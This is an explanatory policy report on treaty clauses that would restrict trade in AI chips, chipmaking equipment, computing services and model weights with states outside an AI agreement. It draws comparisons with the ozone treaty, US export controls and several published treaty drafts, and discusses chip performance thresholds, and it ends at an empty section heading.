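# Restricting trade in AI chips, computing power and models with states outside an AI agreement

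## What a non-party trade restriction is, and why it is proposed for AI

A non-party trade restriction is a treaty clause that requires member states to ban or limit trade in listed goods with states that have not joined. No AI agreement has such a clause today, but draft AI treaties would have members withhold advanced chips, rented computing power and AI models from non-members. These proposals are modeled on Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

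Trade restrictions are proposed because an AI agreement would bind only the states that join it. Suppose a group of states agrees to cap the size of the AI systems that their companies may build. A state outside the group could still buy chips from the members' manufacturers, build systems larger than the cap allows, and invite the members' companies to move there. If the members control the supply of chips, they can make this harder by refusing to sell to that state, which also gives it a reason to join.

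### The bans in the ozone treaty

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes the treaty's text. In its current wording, UNEP's *Article 4* places three core bans on the parties. They began with the chemicals in Annex A, which are CFCs (once common in refrigerators and spray cans) and halons (common in fire extinguishers):

- From 1 January 1990, each party had to ban imports of these chemicals from any non-party.
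- From 1 January 1993, each party had to ban exports of them to any non-party.
- By 1 January 1992, the parties had to draw up a list of products that contain the chemicals. Within a year of the list taking effect, every party that had not objected to it had to ban imports of those products from non-parties.

The import ban hurts producers outside the treaty, who lose the members' markets, while the export ban hurts users outside it, who lose their suppliers. The product ban stops non-parties from avoiding the import ban by putting the refrigerant in a refrigerator and selling that. An AI clause would rely mostly on an export ban, because most outside states would be buyers of chips. An import ban would matter for an outside state that made chips or sold its own models.

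As adopted in 1987, the export ban in UNEP's *Article 4* covered only parties operating under Article 5, the treaty's category for developing countries. The current wording covers every party.

Article 4 also restricts trade in the means of production, though less strictly. Parties must discourage exports of technology for making the chemicals, and they may not offer new subsidies, credits or insurance for exports of plants and equipment that would help a non-party produce them. The AI counterpart is the machinery that makes chips. The article also required the parties to study a ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. A non-party can keep trading if a meeting of the parties finds that it complies anyway.

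Under the treaty, a state that has joined but has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical. The parties could therefore add chemicals to the list without treating every party as bound by the additions. The trade bans on HCFCs, a group added later, date from 1 January 2004. A list of AI chips would need revision far more often, so this definition matters to anyone drafting an AI agreement.

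### How chips, data centres and models fit together

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, does simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, which supply the electricity, the cooling and the fast connections that let many chips work on one problem.

A model begins as a large set of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. During training, chips run the model on examples, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust each weight slightly to shrink the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times, and the result is a file of weights. To use the model, someone loads that file onto chips and enters a question, and the chips use the weights to compute an answer. Each answer takes far less computation than training did, but computation is needed for as long as the model has users.

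The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into it. Four quantities determine that total:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved in practice × seconds of training

An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, so 10,000 of them working at 40 percent of that peak for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. A state that obtains half as many chips can, up to a point, reach the same total by running them for twice as long. A chip ban therefore slows such a state down before it stops it.

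A company can use this hardware without owning it by renting capacity in someone else's data centre, which US lawyers call remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the newest US rule, describes this as using the chips' computing power without receiving the hardware, software or technology itself. A user can also skip training and use a finished model, either through its owner's servers (API access) or by obtaining the weights.

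A trade restriction could apply to chips, computing services or models. These differ in what the supplier still controls after a deal.

| What the outside state buys | What it can do | What the supplier can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Train or run any model within the chips' capacity | Refuse spare parts, support and further sales |
| Rented computing power | Train or run models for the length of the contract | End the service |
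| API access to a model | Put questions to the model and receive answers | End the service |
| Model weights | Run, copy and modify the model on its own chips | Very little |

A restriction at only one of these points pushes demand towards the others. The clearest case so far concerns China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which a trade lawyer wrote for clients, reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as Washington tightened its controls on sales to China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in those countries. The article says that some of the chips probably also went on to China illegally. Import figures alone do not show how many chips were rented out and how many were smuggled.

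### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

Spray cans empty and refrigerators leak, so their owners need new supplies of CFCs, and an export ban starts to hurt once stocks fall. Chips keep working, so an outside state keeps the chips it bought before a ban on new sales and loses only further growth in its computing power. A state that sees the ban coming has every reason to buy early.

How much that loss matters depends on how fast new chips improve. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) suggested letting companies in a middle group of countries buy about 300 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, and doubling that allowance each year for three years to keep up with chip performance. If chips did improve at that rate, a stock of 50,000 H100s would after three years match only 6,250 new chips. An outsider would keep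 its original computing power but fall behind states with access to new chips. That may be enough if the concern is relative position, but it is much less reassuring if the danger lies in what a fixed amount of computing can do, particularly as developers find ways to get more out of the same hardware.

Unlike CFCs, AI chips can be used from another country. CFCs have to be where they are used, so customs officers can enforce a ban on them at the border. When a customer rents computing power from a provider in another state, nothing passes through customs. For years US law applied to shipments of hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale points out that the rule of November 2026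 departs from that advice. A treaty clause that bans only the "export" of chips, in the ordinary sense, would also fail to cover rented computing. Renting does make enforcement easier in one way, because the provider keeps the chips and can cut the customer off.

Model weights are even harder to restrict than chips. Someone has to manufacture every tonne of CFC, so a trade ban limits the quantity that reaches a non-party. A model costs a great deal to train but almost nothing to copy. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Stopping nine out of ten chip shipments cuts a non-party's supply by 90 percent, but stopping nine out of ten copies of a model achieves nothing, because one copy is enough. The weights therefore have to be protected before the first copy gets out.

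A ban on selling AI chips to outside states would be harder to defend as fair than the trade ban in Article 4 of the ozone treaty. The treaty's members stopped selling outsiders a product that they were giving up themselves, and that did harm wherever it was released. Members of an AI agreement would go on buying chips, and most uses of those chips are harmless. Even the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies from its new licence requirement, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat to national security. An outside state could reasonably see a chip ban as a privilege that members grant themselves.

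### US chip controls since 2022

The nearest thing to such a restriction in force is the US system of export controls, under which a seller needs a government licence before listed items may go to certain places, buyers or uses. Its aim is national security, and membership of a treaty plays no part in it. The main steps were these:

- October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) introduced controls on advanced computing chips, on computers that contain them and on certain items for making chips. It also widened its controls on items for supercomputers.
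- October 2023: BIS issued a new package on 17 October, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* recorded. The summary in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* shows how BIS closed several detours. It added a limit on performance density, so that buyers could not simply combine many smaller chips. It applied the licence requirement to about 45 destinations. And it covered companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed state wherever in the world they took delivery.
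- January 2025: The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups. Close allies faced almost no limits and arms-embargoed states remained cut off. Each country in between could receive up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, by Carnegie Endowment's account, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. The rule also controlled the weights of models from the very largest clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters 120 days before most of it would bind them.
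- May 2025: Shortly before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.
- November 2026: BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which it says it never enforced. The same document requires a licence for chips bound for data centres anywhere that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed states. It took effect on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms.

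According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rescission of the Diffusion Rule also removed the control on model weights. The United States now restricts chips and, since November, computing services, but no longer has an export control written specifically for weights. The Diffusion Rule came closest of these measures to a treaty-style incentive, because a government could double its country's allowance by signing an agreement. BIS never enforced the rule, so it offers no evidence on how many governments would have signed.

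### Where international talks stand

Talks between governments have produced much less than a treaty. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Chinese government's version refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (both versions are quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

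In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue on AI was under way. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Separately, 20 countries called in a September 2026 statement for an international institution for AI.

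As of early December 2026, none of these steps includes a trade clause, and the US government has shown little interest in an agreement that could include one. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A trade clause would also have nothing to protect yet, since neither government has accepted a limit on the AI systems it may build.

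US chip controls are separate from the country's negotiations with China over AI. BIS released its remote-access rule on 15 November, the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent confirmed that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence. Washington was therefore tightening supply to the state it was negotiating with. Whether the new rule applies to a company depends on where it has its headquarters, regardless of what its government may have promised about AI.

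## Stating the purpose and choosing a model clause

A drafter has to decide what a trade restriction is for before writing it, because the purpose determines which items the clause covers and when it ends. The existing proposals for AI agreements mix three purposes:

- Incentive: members withhold something that outside states want, and supply it to states that join.
- Fair competition: members stop companies in outside states from winning business by ignoring limits that members' own companies have to obey.
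- Containment: members keep the means of building dangerous AI away from places that nobody can inspect.

An incentive works only if joining ends the restriction. Let V be the value to a state of full access to the members' chips, and C the cost to it of the agreement's limits and inspections. Let s be the share of that access it can get while staying outside, and m the share it would get as a member. Joining pays when

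(m − s) × V > C

Suppose smugglers and outside suppliers could meet 40 percent of a state's needs. If membership brings full access, the state gains 60 percent of V by joining. If the members hold back half of the chips until inspectors are in place, it gains only 10 percent of V, and even modest limits on its own AI companies could outweigh that. The incentive to join therefore depends on reliable supply to members as well as on refusing to sell to outsiders.

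If the purpose is fair competition, the clause needs to restrict what outsiders sell. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a US research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at every mental task). It expects companies outside an agreement to undercut members' companies, which bear the costs of compliance and would then lobby their governments against joining. A ban on importing outside companies' AI services prevents this. A ban on chip exports alone does not, because an outside company can keep selling services that run on chips it already owns. The import ban achieves its purpose once the outside company faces the same limits as its competitors, whether or not its government has joined.

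The need for containment depends on whether anyone can check what a state's chips are doing. Signing the agreement does not make this possible immediately, because the government still has to find its data centres, declare them and let inspectors in. A containment clause should therefore apply to a state until monitoring there works, and apply again if monitoring fails.

These purposes call for opposite policies in some ordinary cases. A state might obey every limit and admit inspectors but refuse to join. Containment would give members no reason to withhold chips from it, and neither would fair competition if its companies face the same limits. But supplying it would remove its reason to join, and other states might copy it. (Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol lets parties trade with such a state.) If a state has joined but not yet declared its data centres, members who want to reward joining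 should supply it at once, while members worried about containment should wait.

### The proposals

MIRI has written the most detailed clause, in two versions. One is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is in an appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Both documents would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require members to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility. Their trade paragraphs are almost identical, but they would put different bodies in charge.

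In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under that article, parties may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under Belfield's agreement, a new international agency would set safeguards for AI, and members would not supply large quantities of the best AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant.

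*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sketches an agreement that would start with the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips. The agreement would cap training at 10^27 operations and limit how fast AI systems run. The essay covers trade in a single sentence, which proposes that signatories' export controls "restrict access to high-end hardware by non-signatories", while signatories could receive technical help in managing their AI systems.

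Two other proposals start from rules inside each country. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organization that certifies whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or AI projects, as meeting oversight standards. States would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting specialized hardware to them. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies, modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Its members would regulate advanced AI at home, share the benefits with other states, and coordinate so that non-members could not undercut either commitment.

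Amadori, Miotti and colleagues propose an agreement in which middle powers would take the lead and apply trade measures to the superpowers, the reverse of the usual direction.

### Which states the restriction covers

In the MIRI texts, the restriction depends on membership. It applies to non-party states and to "entities outside a Party State". This rule is easy to apply at a border, since an exporter only has to check whether the buyer's country has joined the agreement.

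Taiwan shows how a simple membership test can go wrong. Its chipmaker TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, according to Scher and colleagues. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, and the same dispute over its status would arise with an AI agreement. They suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the IAEA. But such a declaration would not make Taiwan a party, so the trade article, read literally, could stop members from selling it chipmaking machines. Counting Taiwan as part of China would avoid that result but start a much larger dispute. The clause therefore needs a category for territories that accept the same duties without being parties.

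Belfield uses compliance as the test, though not consistently. In his main description, the plan would bar exports to states that the agency has not found compliant, but its last stage refers to states that do not take part. These groups could differ, since a member might fail its inspections and a non-member might pass them. The compliance test is clearly better for containment because it also cuts off a member that expels its inspectors.

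Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies and exclude China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and fears of espionage. This limits the clause's value as an incentive, since a restriction cannot persuade a state to join an agreement that will not admit it. He replies that China was worse off under the controls in force when he wrote, which gave it no way to regain access to advanced chips, whereas his agreement would at least offer one if China's assurances could be verified. But China would have to accept safeguards written by an agency that its rivals control.

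Trager and colleagues propose certifying jurisdictions rather than individual companies. A careful company in an uncertified country would then lose its export market along with the careless ones. This seems harsh on the careful company, but it gives businesses a reason to press their government to adopt the standards, and foreign customs officers don't have to judge companies one by one.

A trade restriction by middle powers would put some pressure on the superpowers, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control parts of the supply chain that the United States cannot easily replace. Belfield similarly argues that if Washington excluded its allies from a joint AI project, they could slow a US-only project by withholding their chips, talent and energy. A coalition of middle powers could probably only slow the superpowers at first, since both already have large stocks of chips.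 To work as an incentive, the restriction would also have to outweigh any retaliation the superpowers could impose.

### Which items members withhold

The operative text in Scher and colleagues is Article VI, paragraph 4. It begins "No Party sells or transfers AI chips or AI chip manufacturing equipment" and then makes an exception for transfers that the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the agreement's technical staff, has authorized and tracks. Three rules follow:

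- A sale of AI chips within or between parties "has a presumption of approval and is tracked by the CTB".
- A sale of manufacturing equipment within or between parties "does not have a presumption of approval". The Executive Council must agree to it by consensus, after assessing "the risk of diversion or withdrawal from the Agreement of the receiving Party".
- A sale of either to a non-party "has a presumption of denial".

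In export licensing, a presumption of denial means that officials refuse a sale unless the applicant shows why it should be an exception. Article VI therefore leaves room for exceptions, but it gives no grounds for granting one. Article I is stricter, allowing only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. A drafter who borrows this text should decide which of the two rules governs. If exceptions are possible, the clause should list the grounds for them, and working inspections in the buyer's country would be an obvious one.

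The paper treats equipment more strictly because it lasts longer and produces more. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a sale has a fairly short effect, while a factory can make new chips for many years. Scher and colleagues worry most about a state that joins, builds up its own chip industry, and then leaves. Suppose one state imports 100,000 chips, another imports the machines to make 100,000 chips a year, and both then withdraw. After five years, the first still has at most 100,000 ageing chips, while the second could have made 500,000 if it could keep its factory supplied with parts and materials.

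This is a good argument for containment, but it leaves less incentive to join. Joining greatly benefits a state that wants to buy chips but does much less for one that wants to make them, because members can still refuse to supply it with chipmaking machines.

Paragraph 5 of Article VI also covers advanced chips other than AI chips, and the equipment for making them. The agreement defines advanced chips as those made on a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. Members may sell these items to outsiders only with authorization, and there is no presumption for or against granting it. Belfield, by contrast, wants to restrict only the best AI chips and the very advanced equipment needed to produce them. He estimated in 2024 that those chips made up less than 1 percent of all chips made on processes below 7 nanometres. The broader list would increase the pressure on outsiders, but it would also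 give many more exporters a reason to oppose the agreement.

Paragraph 4 also does not exempt small quantities. Members' own residents may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned training level. One small shipment to an outsider would therefore do little harm, though many could add up to a large cluster. An exemption would need a way to add up purchases by related buyers. Belfield avoids part of the problem by restricting only large quantities, but he does not say how large.

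Hardware rules alone also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after three years an outside state could use its old chips to train a model that would originally have needed 27 times as much computing. For this reason, MIRI's drafts pair the trade article with a ban on certain AI research. They also forbid members to give anyone money, teaching or chips for that research.

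None of these measures stops an outside company from selling AI services to customers in member states. Article VI covers sales and transfers by parties, and it lets outsiders rent monitored chips in members' data centres. The import ban on outside AI services appears in MIRI's later explanation of how the agreement would deal with non-parties, so a drafter who copies only Article VI would leave it out.

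The import rule in Trager and colleagues covers goods as well as services, which makes it harder to apply. A customs officer can identify a refrigerator that contains CFCs, but a car designed with an uncertified AI model looks like any other car. The exporter would have to document its use of AI, and somebody in the exporting country would have to check that record. A ban on outside AI services would be simpler to enforce because the customer buys the service itself.

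### When the restriction ends

Under the MIRI drafts, chip sales to a state move from a presumption of denial to a presumption of approval as soon as it joins. But the new member still faces controls on its chips. Members must give the technical body 14 days' notice of any transfer, and Scher and colleagues would have inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. If the inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off.

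Moving the check from the border to the data centre is the best answer in any of the proposals to the conflict between rewarding members and containing danger. A state can receive chips soon after joining, while the other members keep some assurance that it will not misuse them. There is still a gap at the start, because Article V gives members 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find and register their existing chips. A state that joins years later would need its own deadline.

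The same drafts try to prevent a state from joining to get chips and then leaving. According to MIRI's summary of the withdrawal article, a departing state must spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large chip clusters and other assets that it could use to build superintelligence. After that, it can still face what the agreement calls protective actions, which escalate from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware. A state outside the agreement that already owns chips therefore risks more than losing its supply. Scher and colleagues count being able to make and hold chips without facing such actions as a benefit of joining. Article 4 of the ozone treaty contains no comparable threat, so the success of its trade bans is weak evidence of how states would react to one.

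Belfield would introduce the restriction slowly, in four phases:

- Members give each advanced AI chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
- Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder is responsible for a chip that goes missing. Auditors check a random sample.
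- Manufacturers build security features into new chips. These could confirm a chip's location, limit its connections to other chips, or stop it working without regular approval.
- Members withhold advanced chips from states that stay outside the safeguards.

The order makes sense, because a ban on sales does little if nobody knows where the chips are. But it gives states outside the agreement years to stockpile. Belfield answers that chips are hard to stockpile because older ones soon cannot compete with the newest. This does little to help containment, since those states can still use the older chips.

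His clause is vaguer about how the restriction ends. He writes that if a country comes into compliance, the participating states "can reassess". That leaves the exporters free to keep refusing, perhaps for commercial or political reasons. A government weighing expensive inspections would want to know that it will get chips if it accepts them. The clause would be a stronger incentive if it required members to lift the restriction within a fixed period after the agency finds the country in compliance, unless the agency reverses that finding.

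Aguirre's single sentence implies that the restriction ends on signing, but it sets no schedule or conditions. His proposal would rely more on the chips themselves. Chips in large clusters would need regular permission from a remote authority, which could stop them by withholding it. If this worked reliably, members could ship chips to a new signatory before they fully trusted it. In principle they could also ship them to an outsider, though Aguirre does not propose that.

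His higher cap also lowers what members must offer. It is a thousand times MIRI's limit on training runs, so a state gives up much less by signing his agreement (C is smaller), and the same chip restriction is more likely to persuade it to join. Drafters should therefore set the trade clause and the training limit together.

### Who decides

In the 2025 paper, the United States and China run the agreement as the first members of its Executive Council, which can add others but acts only by consensus. Each can also veto the technical body's decisions, so either could stop a Dutch company from selling a chipmaking machine to South Korea, even if the Netherlands and South Korea were both members. The technical body also authorizes chip transfers, so either government could apparently block those, despite the presumption of approval.

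*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would instead create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the parties would elect the other ten. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and no member would have a veto. A smaller state would probably find this more attractive, because two large powers could not cut off its supply by themselves. The United States and China might find it less attractive. Scher and colleagues defend their smaller council by arguing that fewer decision-makers can respond faster and that both powers have to take part for any agreement to work.

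The other proposals separate judging compliance from deciding whether to sell. The agency Belfield proposes would set standards and monitor compliance, while each exporting state applied its own controls. Aguirre's proposed agency would agree on computing limits with the signatories, and he also leaves export controls to them. This fits how governments already license exports, but one state could interpret the rules more loosely than the others and take their customers. The drafters would need at least a common list of controlled items and a duty to report refusals, so that a buyer refused by one member cannot simply turn to another.

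The table sets out the terms of the proposals that specify most of them.

| Proposal | States under restriction | Items | What ends the restriction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Non-parties; for equipment, parties as well | AI chips, other advanced chips, chipmaking equipment | Joining, for AI chips; approval of each sale, for chipmaking equipment | Technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes; both must approve sales of AI chipmaking equipment to parties |
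| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | The same | The same | The same | Agency under a 15-seat council |
| Belfield | States without certified safeguards | Large quantities of the best AI chips, and the equipment to make them | A finding of compliance, after which members can reassess | Agency judges compliance; exporting states control sales |
| Aguirre | Non-signatories | High-end AI hardware | Signing, by implication | Each signatory, through its export controls |
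| Trager and colleagues | Uncertified jurisdictions | Imports of goods made with AI; exports of specialized hardware | Certification | International organization certifies; states apply the bans |

### Writing separate rules for chips, equipment and services

MIRI's text is the best starting point for containment, because it requires each chip to be kept where inspectors can monitor it. It is less dependable as an incentive while two governments can veto a member's supplies. The proposal by Trager and colleagues is the better model for fair competition, since it applies to what outsiders sell. Belfield addresses competition through chip supply, asking why states with AI rules would export their best chips to a "compute haven", his term for a country that attracts AI companies by leaving them unregulated. Refusing to export chips would stop such a haven from growing, but it would not keep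 the haven's existing services out of members' markets. Aguirre proposes a different safeguard against being undercut. The United States would pause large training runs first and warn that it might resume them if other countries did not follow. That threat might persuade rivals to comply, but carrying it out would end the limit on training runs.

A single rule for all trade with non-parties would serve at least one of the purposes badly. A drafter could write three:

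- For AI chips, members refuse sales to non-parties. They must supply a new party within a fixed period once inspectors can monitor the receiving facility, without a further vote.
- For chipmaking equipment, members decide case by case even when the buyer is a party. They publish the criteria and give reasons for a refusal.
- For AI services from outside, members ban imports until an independent body certifies that the supplier's home country applies equivalent limits, whether or not that country has joined.

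The chip rule still gives nothing to a state that accepts inspections but stays outside the agreement. This is deliberate if the members want that state to join. If they care more about containment, they can replace "non-parties" with "states without working inspections", though some governments will then accept inspections and never sign. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist today. No government has therefore had to make this choice, and the first members can still choose the wording that fits the purpose they care about most.

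## Deciding which chips and equipment to control

An exporter must be able to tell from a product's data sheet whether a trade clause covers the product. The phrase "AI chip" is too vague for that, because phones, cars and games consoles also contain chips that run AI models. The clause needs a numerical threshold to separate the chips it covers from ordinary ones. The drafters must also decide whether to restrict the memory, machines and software used to make AI chips.

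### Where members could cut off supply

Engineers design an AI chip with specialized software. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then prints the circuits onto silicon using lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern with light. A packaging company mounts the finished piece of silicon, called a die, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which delivers data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Finally, a server maker installs the chips, often eight at a time, in a computer for a data centre.

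Members could stop trade at any of these stages. The timings below are rough, and they assume that no outside supplier takes over.

| Item | What a ban achieves | How soon it has an effect | Ordinary trade it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Stops growth in the outside state's computing power | At once for new data centres; chips already there run on for years | Some top graphics cards; chips for research and business |
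| Servers | Stops buyers from getting the same chips inside a larger product | As for chips | Little, if the list names only servers with listed chips |
| HBM | Limits how many AI chips outside chipmakers can assemble | Months, once their stocks run out | Some supercomputers and network equipment |
| Fabrication and packaging | Stops outside designers from ordering AI chips from members' factories | A few months, the time a batch takes to make | Phone, television and car chips from the same production lines |
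| Lithography and other machines | Limits how many advanced chips an outside state can make at home | Years, or sooner if members also withhold parts and repairs | Machines for ordinary chips |
| Design software | Makes new chips slower and costlier to design | Years, because factories can keep making existing designs | Almost all chip design |

Finished chips are the most useful incentive because almost every state with plans for AI wants them, and members can start shipping them soon after a state joins. The list also has to include servers. Under US rules, a listed chip stays controlled even after someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), and a treaty would need the same rule.

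A ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) affects only states that make their own AI processors, since a state that buys finished chips gets the memory with them. China makes its own processors, and a shortage of HBM appears to limit its output. Few other products use HBM, so restricting it would disrupt little of members' ordinary trade.

The clause also has to cover foundry work. Otherwise, an outside company that could not buy AI chips could design its own and order them from a member's factory. Foundry work is the hardest item to restrict neatly because the same production lines also make phone chips.

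Controls on chipmaking machines take the longest to have an effect, but the US list of controlled machines goes well beyond lithography. According to Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing* (2023), the October 2023 rules added machines that grow layers of silicon, clean wafers, and inspect the masks that carry the circuit pattern. A factory needs all of these, so a state that finds a substitute for one machine still lacks the rest. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes part of the expansion as an apparent attempt to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions.

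Chip design software is the weakest candidate for control. Users can keep using the copies they have, and engineers need the same programs to design chips for ordinary products such as washing machines. BIS restricted sales of the software to China in May 2025 but lifted the restriction about five weeks later, which was too soon to show any effect on chip design.

A first list could therefore cover AI chips, servers that contain them, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), foundry and packaging work on chips above the threshold, and the most advanced chipmaking machines. MIRI's list is longer and includes every chip made on a 28-nanometre or more advanced process.

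### Setting the threshold

US rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers processed

The bit length is the number of binary digits that the chip uses for each number. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from looking twice as powerful because its maker quotes the speed for shorter numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

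The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Its TPP is 148 × 16, or about 2,370, roughly 15 percent of the H100's.

TPP scores can be added across chips. The November 2026 rule sets its limit for data centres that serve Chinese companies at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites a similar figure from TechCrunch, about 750 H100s or H200s. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100, which helps when a model is answering users' questions, but the two chips have the same TPP because TPP doesn't measure memory.

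The first US threshold, from October 2022, covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which calculated about as fast as an H100 but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the die in square millimetres

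Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip falls in the top tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The table applies this test to the two Nvidia chips and an invented small one.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result under the October 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Top tier |
| Invented small chip | 4,000 | 200 | 20.0 | Top tier, because of its density |
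| H20 | 2,370 | 814 | 2.9 | Below both tiers |

A threshold based on TPP alone would miss the small chip, even though four of these chips match an H100. To get the chip's performance density below 5.92, the designer would have to spread the same performance over at least 676 square millimetres. Four of these larger chips would use more than three times as much silicon as one H100, which would make this way of avoiding the controls expensive.

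They would still fall in a second tier, for chips that are less powerful but can train large models. This tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 narrowly misses both sets of criteria. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for it anyway, and the requirement referred to the speed of its memory and connections. A treaty threshold should include a limit on memory speed from the start.

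Chip designers will aim just below any published limit. BIS tried to allow for this with what *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* calls a "grey zone". Sellers have to notify the government before exporting certain chips close to the limit, and BIS can restrict those chips later. A similar rule in a treaty would give members some warning, but exporters would be less certain about future sales.

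A fixed threshold also covers more lower-end products as chips improve. A threshold of 4,800 was about 30 percent of the H100's score when that chip was new, but it is 13 percent of the score of Nvidia's later B200 (about 36,000). If chip performance doubles every two years, a product that stays at a tenth of the leading chip's performance will rise from 1,580 to 6,320 in four years and cross the threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, already exceeded the threshold in 2022 with a score of about 5,300.

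Members could raise the threshold as ordinary chips improve, but better training methods also let developers do more with the same hardware. If the controls are meant as an incentive, a threshold set at a fixed share of the best chip's performance works well, because it always withholds the chips buyers want most. If the goal is containment, the threshold has to stay fixed or fall, and members have to accept that it will cover more ordinary goods each year. The threshold should be set in an annex that a technical body reviews every year, and the old one should stay in force until members agree on a replacement.

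### How long a sales ban takes to be felt

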